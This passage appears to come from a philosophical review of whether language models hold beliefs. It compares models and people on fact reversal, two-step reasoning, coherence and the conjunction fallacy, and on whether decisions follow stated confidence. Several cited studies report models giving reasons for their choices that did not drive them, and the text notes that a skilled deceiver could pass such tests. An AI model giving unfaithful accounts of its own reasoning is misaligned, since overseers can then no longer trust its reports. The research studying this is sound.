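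A model may fail to reverse a fact and still believe it. A student of French may translate *grenouille* into English but fail to recall the French for "frog". She still believes that the two words match, and would say yes if asked whether *grenouille* means "frog". A question that contains both names, such as "Did Uriah Hawthorne compose *Abyssal Melodies*?", would likewise help to distinguish a fact that the model lacks from one that it can recall in only one direction.

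### Combining two stored facts

Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" takes two steps, identifying John Lennon as the performer and then Yoko Ono as his spouse. A model that answers correctly may have taken both steps, or it may have memorised the answer from a text that mentions Ono and the song together. To rule out memorisation, Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, left out questions whose starting name (here, *Imagine*) and answer might have appeared together in training.

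In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on invented facts about 693 trios, such as Russ, his wife Hay, and her birthplace, a city called Showing. For 450 trios, the training also included a two-step question like "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. The test used the other 243. The models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the two-step questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

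One possible cause is the order of the layers. A model that answers immediately has to retrieve "Hay" in an earlier layer and Hay's birthplace in a later one. If the weights that store the birthplace are too early in the network, the model retrieves the name too late to use it. But if that were the only obstacle, about half the pairs of facts would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy would be above chance. Even when Balesni and colleagues trained Llama to store the facts in the right order, accuracy stayed at chance.

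Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer a better explanation, based on a small network they trained from scratch on symbolic facts. The network answered new two-step questions well if the second fact had already served as the second step of some other question in training. It failed if that fact had appeared only by itself. When a network learns a single fact, such as Hay's birthplace, its lower layers retrieve the answer, and its upper layers learn only to pass it to the output. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up the birthplace from an internal representation of Hay, as a two-step question requires. When the researchers trained those layers to do this, accuracy on the failing questions improved. A looped network, which runs the same layers twice, also succeeded.

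The remedy may not work under ordinary training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, note that many such experiments train a network to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. When trained to predict every token, an earlier looped design answered almost none of the questions whose intermediate name had never appeared in a two-step example. The accuracy of their own design rose and then fell, although it could still recall both facts.

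Large models have some of this ability. Balesni and colleagues found that models could combine an invented fact with one from pre-training. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. Models could also combine two invented facts when both had appeared in the same training document. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), Gemma-2-27B solved puzzles that might pair national parks with capital cities without naming the countries. There is evidence that it first formed a representation of the unstated link.

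But the ability is fragile. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested one of the simplest possible questions, in which a model has to follow a link to a person and then retrieve that person's birth year. Only models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did better than the rest. They scored about 50 per cent, and lost most of their advantage when 500 tokens of background text were added. These models are small by 2026 standards, and Balesni and colleagues saw signs that the gap between immediate and written answers shrinks as models grow, though larger models may simply have memorised more of the answers.

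### Inferences made in writing

Since written steps help so much, it matters whether an inference that a model makes only in its chain of thought shows that its stored beliefs are integrated. Stich's account suggests that it does. He asks whether a belief can serve as a premise, and a model that writes "Russ is married to Hay" and then "Hay was born in Showing" has used both stored facts as premises. People also reason in steps that they can put into words, and someone who has to write those steps down to reach a conclusion still believes the premises.

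Stich discusses an experiment in which men found one of two photographs of a woman more attractive without noticing that someone had enlarged her pupils in it. Some of them might have noticed if asked. Stich suggests that the question would then lead them to form a new belief, whereas asking a woman for her mother's maiden name only brings to mind a belief she already had. A model that has to write out the steps to reach a conclusion is more like the men. Before the question, it had at most two beliefs, about Russ's wife and Hay's birthplace, and none about where Russ's wife was born. Afterwards, the instance that wrote out the steps may have that belief, but the weights are unchanged and the next conversation starts without it.

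Writing out intermediate facts also helps only when something prompts the model to do it. Suppose a model has learned that Hay's city has closed its airport, and a user asks for help planning a surprise visit by Russ to his wife's birthplace. Writing down the city's name may lead the model to use the stored fact about the closure and change the plan. If it goes straight to booking a flight, the stored fact has no effect. Someone relying on the model would care about this difference, so a test of integration should include tasks that do not tell the model which facts to look up.

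Writing out reasoning helps less when a model must recall a fact in reverse. A model asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies* has no intermediate fact to write down. It could list composers and recall the works of each. A similar search through celebrities might find Tom Cruise from his mother's name, but this method would be slow for finding an obscure person.

Written and unwritten steps are also becoming harder to distinguish. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trains models to take intermediate steps in their hidden states, and reports accuracy on two-step questions similar to that of written reasoning. If integration counted only when a model wrote no intermediate steps, such a model would have integrated beliefs, but an otherwise similar model that wrote its steps down would not. It is more reasonable to count both kinds of inference as integration, and to record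 separately how much prompting each one needs.

### Training on the consequences

If a model can work out consequences in writing, developers can have it do so in advance and train it on the results. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, did this with Llama-2-7B. To add a new fact, they proceed as follows:

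1. They give the model the fact, for example that country music originated in the United Kingdom.
2. The model writes statements that follow from it, some of which draw on other facts, such as that country music and the steam train come from the same country.
3. They discard statements that are inconsistent with the new fact.
4. They train the model on the fact and the remaining statements.

The method can also start from claims the model itself generates. The model then estimates how likely each claim and its consequences are to be true, and the training uses the most probable consistent set.

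On questions that combined a new fact with others, accuracy was 0.7 per cent after ordinary training on ten new facts and 41.7 per cent after the best version of deductive closure training. With 1,000 new facts, accuracy was 4.1 and 15.4 per cent respectively. The method also reduced the reversal curse. After training on sentences such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", the model named the child when given the parent 48.3 per cent of the time, up from 2.2 per cent. For invented people and their descriptions, the gains were much smaller, from 3.7 to 10.7 per cent in one direction and from 3.0 to 15.7 per cent in the other.

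A sceptic could reply that the method only adds consistent sentences to a stored list. The weights now store "Karen Lawrence's child is Jennifer Lawrence" as a separate sentence, which might remain unchanged if the first fact changed again. But people store conclusions too. Sydney may remember that there is no beer in the kitchen long after she has forgotten why. The relevant test is whether she would revise that conclusion if she learned that somebody had moved the beer back. Researchers could test a model in the same way. They could teach it a fact with this method, later teach it that the fact has changed, and check whether it drops the consequences it generated the first time.

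## The same standards applied to people

It is an open question whether a model trained on a fact and its consequences would drop the consequences once the fact changed. People often keep believing the consequences. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked 60 female high-school students, and then 144 female undergraduates, to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. They told each participant that she had got 10, 17 or 24 right out of 25 (Changing Minds, *Belief Perseverance*), but they had assigned these scores at random. When the experimenters admitted this, the participants understood and accepted it, but those given high scores still rated their own ability higher, and expected to do better next time, than those given low scores.

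In Ross and colleagues' second experiment, observers watched a participant get her score and then heard the experimenters explain that the score meant nothing. The observers also kept their impressions of her, so pride cannot be the whole cause. A fuller explanation that described how impressions outlast their evidence generally corrected the participants' views of themselves.

Participants had just learned that the experimenters had deceived them, so some may not have fully trusted the correction. Their feelings may also have outlasted their belief in the scores. In a dissertation on debriefing, Miketta reports that people who thought other players had excluded them from a virtual ball game felt worse for several hours, even after a careful explanation. A participant with a score of 10 may have known that it meant nothing but still felt discouraged when she predicted her next result.

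In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman defended people who keep a belief after the evidence for it is gone. He argued that nobody can keep track of their reasons for everything they believe, so people often cannot tell when they have lost the evidence for a belief. This defence suits a belief someone has held for years better than one they formed that afternoon from a single score.

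### The conjunction fallacy

People also break the rules of probability, even on much easier questions than the one about the textile plant. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent chose it. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

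The students seem to have judged by resemblance. When other participants ranked how closely Linda matched the typical member of each group, their average rankings correlated at 0.98 with the rankings by probability. When the description said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

Tversky and Kahneman then changed the question in several ways to help people see the mistake. They also tried a problem about patients' symptoms. In another problem, about a survey of men in British Columbia, they asked how many of the men had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one.

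| Question | Participants | Share breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linda, original choice | 142 students | 85% |
| Linda, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 students | 57% |
| Linda, as a choice of which statement to bet $10 on | 60 students | 56% |
| Linda, for graduates who had taken several statistics courses | 64 students | 36% |
| A patient's likely symptoms | 103 physicians | 91% on average |
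| Heart attacks, as percentages | 147 students | 65% |
| Heart attacks, as numbers out of 100 men | 117 students | 25% |
| The same, after also estimating how many men were over 55 | 360 students | 11% |

A common criticism is that the participants misunderstood the question. Seeing "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller", they might have taken it to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. This may explain some of the errors, since the "whether or not" wording reduced them, but it does not explain the physicians' answers. Of the 62 physicians asked, 60 said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

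Another criticism is that "probable" can mean something like "plausible" in ordinary speech. Tversky and Kahneman therefore used a game that did not mention probability. The game used a die with four green faces and two red ones. The experimenters would roll it 20 times, and a student would win $25 if the sequence she chose came up. One choice was RGRRR (R for red, G for green). Another was GRGRRR, which is the same sequence with a G in front, so anyone who won with it would also have won with the shorter one. Of the students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence, which has a larger share of green.

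The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1996 that many such biases disappear when people are asked about frequencies. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with Gigerenzer's approach but not with his wish to discredit the original findings. The heart-attack results support a similar compromise, since asking for numbers of men removed more than half of the errors, but a quarter of the students still made an error.

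Tversky and Kahneman designed their questions to produce errors, so the percentages do not measure how often people reason this way in daily life. In a later experiment by Shafir, Smith and Osherson, as summarised in *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023), students gave conjunctions an average probability of 0.567 and their parts 0.537, a much smaller violation than the one for Linda. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) adds that averages can break the rule when very few individuals do, and can obey it when many individuals break it.

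*Surprisingly Rational* explains the errors as probability theory plus noise. Suppose someone's underlying probability is 0.30 for "bank teller" and 0.28 for "feminist bank teller", and each of her answers is off by a random amount, typically about 0.1. She will then rank the two in the wrong order about 44 per cent of the time. If the second probability were 0.10, she would do so only about 8 per cent of the time. The theory therefore explains why the error is more common when the added detail is likely to be true. But random errors that are as likely to be too high as too low cannot reverse the order more than half the time, so they cannot account for the 85 per cent error rate in the Linda problem. Tversky and Kahneman reject the idea that people have a coherent set of beliefs disturbed by error, and their explanation fits the Linda result better.

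### Unconnected political opinions

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse asked whether people's opinions about different subjects are connected. He called this connection "constraint", which covers both how well a person's opinion on one matter predicts their opinion on another and how far a change in one opinion would make them change others. Tests of knowledge editing measure the second of these in models.

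Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a sample of the whole electorate, on issues such as federal housing and foreign aid. The table gives the average strength of the connection between opinions, where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one.

| Opinions compared | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
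| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for working men against the rich, but he also felt strongly that private business should run housing and electric power. Converse classified only about 2.5 per cent of the public as ideologues, meaning people who actively judged politics by a broad principle such as liberalism or conservatism.

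If each person's opinions fitted together in an individual way that averages could not reveal, their answers should have stayed the same over time. Converse's team asked the same people the same questions about every two years. On a typical issue, only about 13 in 20 gave an answer on the same side as before, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from guessing. Converse estimated from voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

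He also found that people's third answers could be predicted as well from their first answers as from their second. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the second answers would have predicted the third better. Converse proposed that some people had a stable opinion on an issue and the rest answered as if tossing a coin. On the typical issue, that would mean about 30 per cent had an opinion and 70 per cent did not, since 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65, or 13 in 20.

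In 1975 another political scientist, Christopher Achen, replied that vague questions could produce unstable answers even if opinions did not change. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged people's answers to many questions on the same subject and found that these averages were almost as stable as party loyalty. Smolin and Wilder use a similar idea for models, inferring one hidden value from many imperfect answers. Wattenberg (2019), in *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems*, argues that the public has also changed, with ideologues becoming more common since Converse wrote. Kalmoe (2020) still treats constraint and stability as signs of an ideology, but regards neither as necessary or sufficient.

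### Minimal rationality, fragments and the preface

Philosophers have tried to explain how someone can have beliefs and still reason this badly. Christopher Cherniak, in *Minimal Rationality* (1986), proposed that a believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that would serve her aims, and must sometimes remove contradictions among her beliefs. Somebody who never drew any conclusion from "there is beer in the fridge" would not believe it, but somebody who missed a few conclusions still could. One of Cherniak's examples is a man who knows that flames ignite petrol but holds a lighted match near a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. He has the belief but does not recall it when he needs it.

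Cherniak says a believer must make "some" of the appropriate inferences but doesn't specify how many, so an opponent could object that a thermostat makes some too. He partly answers this by noting that inferences differ in difficulty. Missing an obvious one counts more against having the belief than missing one that would take a mathematician a week.

David Lewis explained contradictions differently in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He had once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. His beliefs were in fragments that guided him in different situations, and he never believed all three things together. When he noticed the conflict, he concluded that both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

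In "Seeing and Believing" (2008), Andy Egan argued that fragmentation can even be an advantage. If people automatically believe much of what they perceive, some of those beliefs will be false, and fragmentation can keep a false belief from immediately affecting all the others.

A model that gives a probability of 0.60 when asked directly but implies 0.45 in its other answers might likewise have two fragments of belief. This description is useful only if it predicts which questions will bring out which number. Otherwise one could excuse any contradiction by adding another fragment, and even a random text generator would count as having thousands of sets of beliefs.

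In the preface paradox, by contrast, the author has already noticed the conflict and has good reason to leave it in place. Giving up all 200 of her claims, each with a credence of 0.99, would remove the contradiction, but she would lose about 198 true beliefs to avoid two false ones. She also doesn't have to believe every combination of her claims. The first 68 are more likely than not to all be true, but the first 69 are not, because 0.99⁶⁹ is just under a half. So a test that asks a model for 200 facts and then asks whether the list contains a mistake should not count "probably" as a failure.

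### The parity argument

The human results support an argument in defence of language models.

1. People regularly fail the standards of coherence and integration.
2. People have beliefs.
3. So a subject can fail these standards and still have beliefs.
4. So a model's failing them does not show that it has no beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder similarly point out that critics fault models for things people also do: changing their decisions when a choice is framed differently, acting against their stated views, and breaking the rules of probability.

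The second premise is true of people in general, but not of every person on every subject. Converse concluded that many Americans had no belief at all about whether government or business should run housing and power, because their answers varied at random over time. Anyone who accepts this inference for voters should also accept it for models. ChatGPT 4.5, which kept changing its ranking of waffles and eggs, may have had no view about how they compare.

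The last step is weaker than it looks, because there is other evidence that people have beliefs. The people who answered the Linda problem, for example, found their way to the experiment and could explain their answers. Those who doubt that models have beliefs do not accept that there is comparable evidence for models, so for them a model's failure matters more. The argument also gives no positive reason to think that a model has beliefs, since it only removes an objection that relies on failure alone.

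### Which failures count

How strongly a failure counts against belief depends on how often believers fail in the same way, compared with systems that have no beliefs. On the Linda question, 85 per cent of the students answered wrongly, whereas a system that tossed a coin would do so half the time, so a wrong answer is no sign of guessing. But a system that only reproduced the kind of thing people write would probably get it wrong too, so the question does little to show whether a model has beliefs.

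Questions that people answer reliably are more useful. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 96 students ranked predictions about a runner whose best time for the mile was 4 minutes 6 seconds, and none ranked "under 4 minutes" as more probable than "under 4:06". If a model often got this wrong, the parity argument would not apply, because people do not make that mistake.

Older models do worse than people on easy questions, such as reversing a fact or keeping two atomic numbers apart. Newer models are more like people in this respect. Those that Potash tested almost never failed his simplest check and made their larger errors on compound claims.

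A regular pattern in the errors suggests that something other than chance is producing the answers. The students' errors followed Linda's resemblance to a feminist, and resemblance predicts their mistakes on new questions. When Zhu and Griffiths repeatedly asked models for the probability of the same event, the answers varied most for events of middling probability and least for very likely or unlikely ones, as people's answers do. The small-sample account they favour would explain this. With a sample of ten cases, the typical spread would be about 0.16 around a probability of 0.5 and about 0.09 around 0.1. But models learn from text written by people, so they may instead have learned the pattern from human judgements without sharing the process behind it.

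People also notice and repair some of their errors. When Tversky and Kahneman's team showed 24 physicians their mistakes, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers. Converse describes an experiment by William McGuire, who scattered the premises and conclusions of a few logical arguments through a long questionnaire. He never told the students that the statements were connected, yet when they filled in the questionnaire again a week later, their answers were more consistent, apparently because the questions had brought related beliefs to mind together. But when Tversky and Kahneman gave 58 students the correct argument about Linda alongside the mistaken one, 65 per cent found the mistaken one more convincing.

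A model with fixed weights and no stored memory could not pass McGuire's test, because nothing about it would have changed a week later. It can still correct itself within a conversation, and a memory like BeliefBank's could keep the correction for later conversations. To tell whether a model is correcting an error or just agreeing with the challenge, a researcher should also challenge some of its correct answers, since a model that apologises equally readily for right and wrong answers has not detected an error.

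### The same questions for people and models

Few studies give people and models the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) gave both a conjunction problem about whether a woman was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. Ten of 20 people chose the longer description, as did GPT-3.5 in 18 of 20 runs. All ten people who answered correctly explained that a conjunction is less likely than one of its parts. The other ten pointed to the woman's appearance, clothing and behaviour, and GPT-3.5 gave similar reasons.

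GPT-3.5 therefore did worse than people and made the same kind of mistake, but the comparison is weak. Twenty runs of one model are more like one person answering 20 times than like 20 people answering once. The model is also several generations old, and newer models have probably processed many discussions of Linda, so a correct answer from one of them could come from memory. A better study would use invented cases in each of the heart-attack formats. If a model's errors also fell when the question asked for numbers of men, as people's did, the model would resemble people in more than one mistake.

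Matched data on people and models appear to be missing for most of the other standards. Smolin and Wilder put their 16 questions about each case to nine models and no people, so nobody knows whether one hidden number would predict a doctor's answers about kidney disease better or worse than a model's. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) challenged models on claims such as 2 + 2 = 4, but relied on earlier literature for how people defend such claims. For integration, researchers could teach people invented facts about Uriah Hawthorne in one order and test them in both orders. They could also give a model a random score on a task, explain that the score was meaningless, and ask it to predict its next result, as Ross and colleagues did with their students.

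## Use in decisions and action

Use is the role that a belief plays in producing someone's reasoning, decisions and actions. Tests of coherence and integration mostly compare one thing a model says with another, so a model could pass all of them and still make decisions that don't reflect what it said. Similarly, a man may tell everyone that the buses in his town never run on time, yet plan every journey by the timetable. His friends would conclude that he trusts the buses more than he admits.

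### Belief as a map

The philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929 that a belief is a map by which we steer. On this view, you believe that a bridge is closed if something in you leads you to take another bridge. An accurate representation that never guided your actions would not count as a belief. In 1927, Ramsey had suggested that a chicken might believe a certain kind of caterpillar to be poisonous, meaning only that it avoids those caterpillars because of earlier bad experiences with them. A chicken can't say what it believes, so its behaviour is the only evidence. Language models, by contrast, produce sentences on almost any subject, and researchers have to find out which of those sentences, if any, affect what the models do.

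Ramsey also showed how to measure a person's credence from their actions. In his essay "Truth and Probability" (1926), a traveller at a crossroads takes the road he thinks is right, then sees someone across the fields who could direct him. Whether he walks over to ask depends on how sure he is. Suppose reaching the right village instead of the wrong one is worth 10 euros to him, and his credence that he is on the right road is *p*. Carrying on without asking then loses him 10 × (1 − *p*) euros on average. If the longest detour he would accept takes effort he values at 3 euros, then 10 × (1 − *p*) = 3, and his credence is 0.7.

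The calculation works only if we know what he wants. If reaching the right village were worth 30 euros to him, the same detour would imply a credence of 0.9. It is hard to know what a language model wants, or whether it wants anything. Some researchers therefore state a goal in the prompt and assume the model adopts it, while others look for patterns of choice that no set of wants could explain.

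### Bets and searches

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 dollars each and told them to maximise their expected winnings. As a warm-up, the models bet on a fair coin in a market that put the chance of heads at 25 per cent. Since the true chance is 50 per cent, the best bet is all 100 dollars on heads. GPT-4o and both Gemini models made this bet, and only the small model Gemma 2 ever bet on the wrong side.

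The researchers then used real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least 100 billion dollars in 2027. They measured each model's confidence by asking for a number and by comparing the probabilities of the tokens for "true" and "false". Then they gave the model the market's odds and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. The models bet at most 79 per cent of the time on the side their own confidence favoured, and the GPT models often bet against it in more than half of the cases. In a version of the task that rewarded caution, most models would have been closer to the best bet if they had not bet.

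When the researchers changed the goal from maximising winnings to the more cautious one, each model mostly kept to the same sides of its bets, with a correlation of about 0.9. So something fairly stable was steering the bets, but it was not the confidence the researchers measured.

One possible explanation is that the model treated the market's odds as evidence. A forecaster who thinks an event 80 per cent likely and then learns that the market says 40 per cent may sensibly lower her estimate, but she would normally move towards the market's figure without passing it. If she settled on 60 per cent, she should still bet that the event will happen. The odds could therefore explain why a model bet less than its stated confidence implied, but not why it bet on the other side, unless it had fully adopted the market's estimate and so had no reason to prefer either side.

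Pal and colleagues also ran a test similar to Ramsey's crossroads. They asked the models trivia questions, such as which drink Pope Clement VIII recognised as Christian in 1592, and measured their confidence in the answers. In a separate conversation they asked the same question, but offered a search tool that always returned the right answer and told the model to use it only if unsure. Since nobody can say exactly how unsure a model should be before it searches, the researchers tested only whether searches became rarer as confidence rose. A score of 1 means that they always did, and 0 means no relation. Most scores were moderately positive, but some were about 0, and models often answered without searching even when their measured confidence was close to zero.

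*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar failure. Models could often state how uncertain they were, but they acted as though mistakes carried almost no penalty, even when the penalties were severe. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports a more favourable result for tasks that a model could accept or decline. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chance of success, although those estimates were too optimistic.

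Pal and colleagues offer two explanations of their results and think both are probably true to some extent. Their methods may have measured confidence badly, or the models may have no fixed confidence to measure. Across their experiments, how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy was only weakly related to how well it matched the model's actions, with an average correlation of 0.17. A well-calibrated model may therefore still not act on its confidence. Telling the two explanations apart requires a method that doesn't treat any single report as the model's belief.

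### Decisions that reveal more than the report

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tried to avoid assumptions about a model's preferences. They describe their tests as a practical version of Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use. A model first receives a patient's details and states the probability that the patient has a certain condition. In a separate context window, it receives the same details and decides whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

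It matters whether a model's stated probability and its decision come from separate conversations. In a single conversation, the two may agree only because the model is continuing its own text. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes this kind of priming from a stable state of the model that shapes both the report and the behaviour, and only the stable state looks like a belief.

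Yamin and colleagues then ask whether a roughly rational decision-maker could hold the reported probability as its real credence and still make these decisions. Such a decision-maker tends to choose the action with the highest expected value, with some randomness. In one standard version, an action whose expected value is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. The value of an action may depend only on what the action is and whether the patient is ill. Without this restriction, any decisions would fit. For example, if a model diagnosed patients by their age, one could say that it liked diagnosing 70-year-olds, without attributing any beliefs about illness to it.

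If a model bases its decisions on the probabilities it reports, two things should be true, and both can be tested. As the reported probability of illness rises, the model should become steadily more likely to choose diagnosis, or whichever action is worth more when the patient is ill. Its report should also include all the relevant information about the patient's condition that it uses to decide. Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.30 for each of 100 patients. It diagnoses 40 of them, of whom 20 are ill, and rules out the condition in the other 60, of whom 10 are ill. Its reports are perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But the patients it diagnosed were three times as likely to be ill as the others, so its decisions used information that its reports left out.

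The second condition alone is not enough. An agent that reported random numbers and made random decisions would satisfy it, because its decisions would contain no information about the patients. Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions together capture everything an outside observer can test without assuming what the agent wants.

The researchers tested Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning effort) on four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In all 16 combinations, the decisions contained information that the reports did not. The researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the report alone, then from the report and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the error by about 15 per cent on average for Llama, but by only 5 or 6 per cent for the other models. The choices mostly moved in the right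 direction. They rose strictly with the reported probability in nine combinations and never clearly fell as it rose in six more. Only Llama's decisions about fever clearly broke this pattern.

A model's reports can lack information that its decisions reflect even when the model isn't withholding anything, because each report may be a noisy reading of a real credence. For example, a model might have a credence of 0.2 for one patient and 0.4 for another but happen to report 0.3 for both. Its decisions would still reflect the difference, so honest but imprecise reports would also fail the test.

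Passing the test would show only that nothing in the data distinguishes the model from a decision-maker who really holds the reported belief, and Yamin and colleagues note that a skilled deceiver could also pass. They checked whether each model's reports were coherent, using the same kind of averaging rule as Potash, and found that the models whose decisions best fitted their reports were not necessarily the most coherent.

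### The reason a model gives

A model's report of why it chose something can also be wrong. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, public policies or software packages. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and each was better than the other on at least one attribute. The models also had to name the attribute that mattered most to their choice.

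From 400 such problems per subject, Freedman and Toni estimated how heavily each model weighted each attribute. Their formula for the probability of choosing option A adds up the differences between the options:

logit Pr(A) = β₀ + β₁*d*₁ + β₂*d*₂ + β₃*d*₃ + β₄*d*₄

Here "logit" means log-odds, *d* is the number of levels by which A beats B on an attribute, and β is the weight of that attribute. Suppose a model's weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 0.4 for durability and 0.6 for safety, and β₀ is zero. Drug A is one level better than B on efficacy and two levels better on durability, but two levels worse on safety. The contributions are 1.5, 0.8 and −1.2, which add up to 1.1, so the formula predicts that the model will choose A about 75 per cent of the time. Efficacy contributes most, so if the model chooses A and gives durability as the deciding reason, that reason does not match its behaviour.

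The formula predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on new problems, compared with 69.2 per cent for a rule that weighted all attributes equally. But the attribute that a model named as its reason was the formula's largest contributor in only 61.0 per cent of cases. Some of these mismatches are minor, because two attributes can contribute almost equally. The named attribute differed from the largest contributor 42 per cent of the time in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap between the two largest contributions, and 11 per cent of the time in the quarter with the largest gap.

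The formula could itself be wrong about what drove a choice, so Freedman and Toni tested 314 cases in which it disagreed with the model. Deleting the attribute that the formula had picked out changed the model's choice in 59 per cent of cases, while deleting the one that the model had named changed it in 36 per cent. The formula therefore identified the more influential attribute more often than the model did. When the researchers replaced durability with the thickness of the border on the drug's label, the models named the border in about 0.2 per cent of cases, so they were not naming attributes at random.

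People also misreport the reasons for their choices. In a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, and none of them gave its position as a reason. The shoppers still had beliefs about stockings, but they lacked an accurate belief about their own choice. A model that chooses the more effective drug and gives its durability as the reason is in a similar position, because its information about efficacy did influence the decision. A model that bets against its own forecast is a harder case, because the forecast seems to have had no influence on the bet.

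### One number behind sixteen answers

If every report is a noisy reading, a researcher can combine many of them. Smolin and Wilder did this in their three fields, inferring one hidden number, *z*, for each case from a model's sixteen answers about it.

For each patient in the kidney field, three of the questions ask how likely the patient is to have the disease, with the answer given as a number, on a five-point scale, or as a choice between five ranges. One asks only whether to screen the patient. The other twelve also ask for a decision but include a rule or pay-offs that determine how likely the disease must be before the model should act. Smolin and Wilder wrote these twelve in matched sets, so that three different wordings call for the same decision.

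Let *p* be the probability that the patient is ill, and count a needless screening as a loss of 1 and a missed case as a loss of *r*. The expected loss is *p* × *r* if the model does not screen and 1 − *p* if it does. Screening has the lower expected loss when 1 − *p* is less than *p* × *r*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). For *r* = 2 this threshold is one third. A bet that wins *r* points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise has the same threshold, because its expected gain, *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*), is positive under the same condition.

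| *r* | Wording with costs | Wording as a bet | Wording with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A missed case costs 2 times as much as a needless screening | Win 2 points if the patient is ill, lose 1 if not | Screen if the probability is at least 33.3% |
| 4 | 4 times as much | Win 4, lose 1 | At least 20% |
| 9 | 9 times as much | Win 9, lose 1 | At least 10% |
| 19 | 19 times as much | Win 19, lose 1 | At least 5% |

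Smolin and Wilder connect the hidden number to each yes-or-no answer with a simple formula, in which *a* = 1 stands for a decision to act:

logit Pr(*a* = 1) = α + β × logit(*z*)

They estimate α and β separately for each question and require β to be positive, so that a higher *z* always makes action more likely. The model's threshold is the value of *z* at which it is equally likely to act or not, where logit(*z*) = −α/β. β determines how sharply the model switches there. For example, if two models both have a threshold of one third, the one with β = 1 acts 40 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.25 and 67 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.5. The one with β = 3 acts 23 and 89 per cent of the time. The stronger models in the study switched more sharply than the weaker ones, which shifted gradually from one decision to the other. For the question that asks for a probability, the formula makes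 the average reply equal to *z*, so *z* can be interpreted as a probability.

The researchers estimated these quantities on most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95. The predictions also explained between 60 and 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weak models scored much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers, or replacing the formula with a more flexible curve, did not improve the predictions.

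This test is quite lenient about scale. A model that acted at 25 per cent whenever its instructions said 10 per cent would do well on it, as long as it always made the same mistake. Smolin and Wilder therefore ran a stricter version, with one α and one β for all the wordings and the stated threshold τ in the formula:

logit Pr(*a* = 1) = α + β × [logit(*z*) − logit(τ)]

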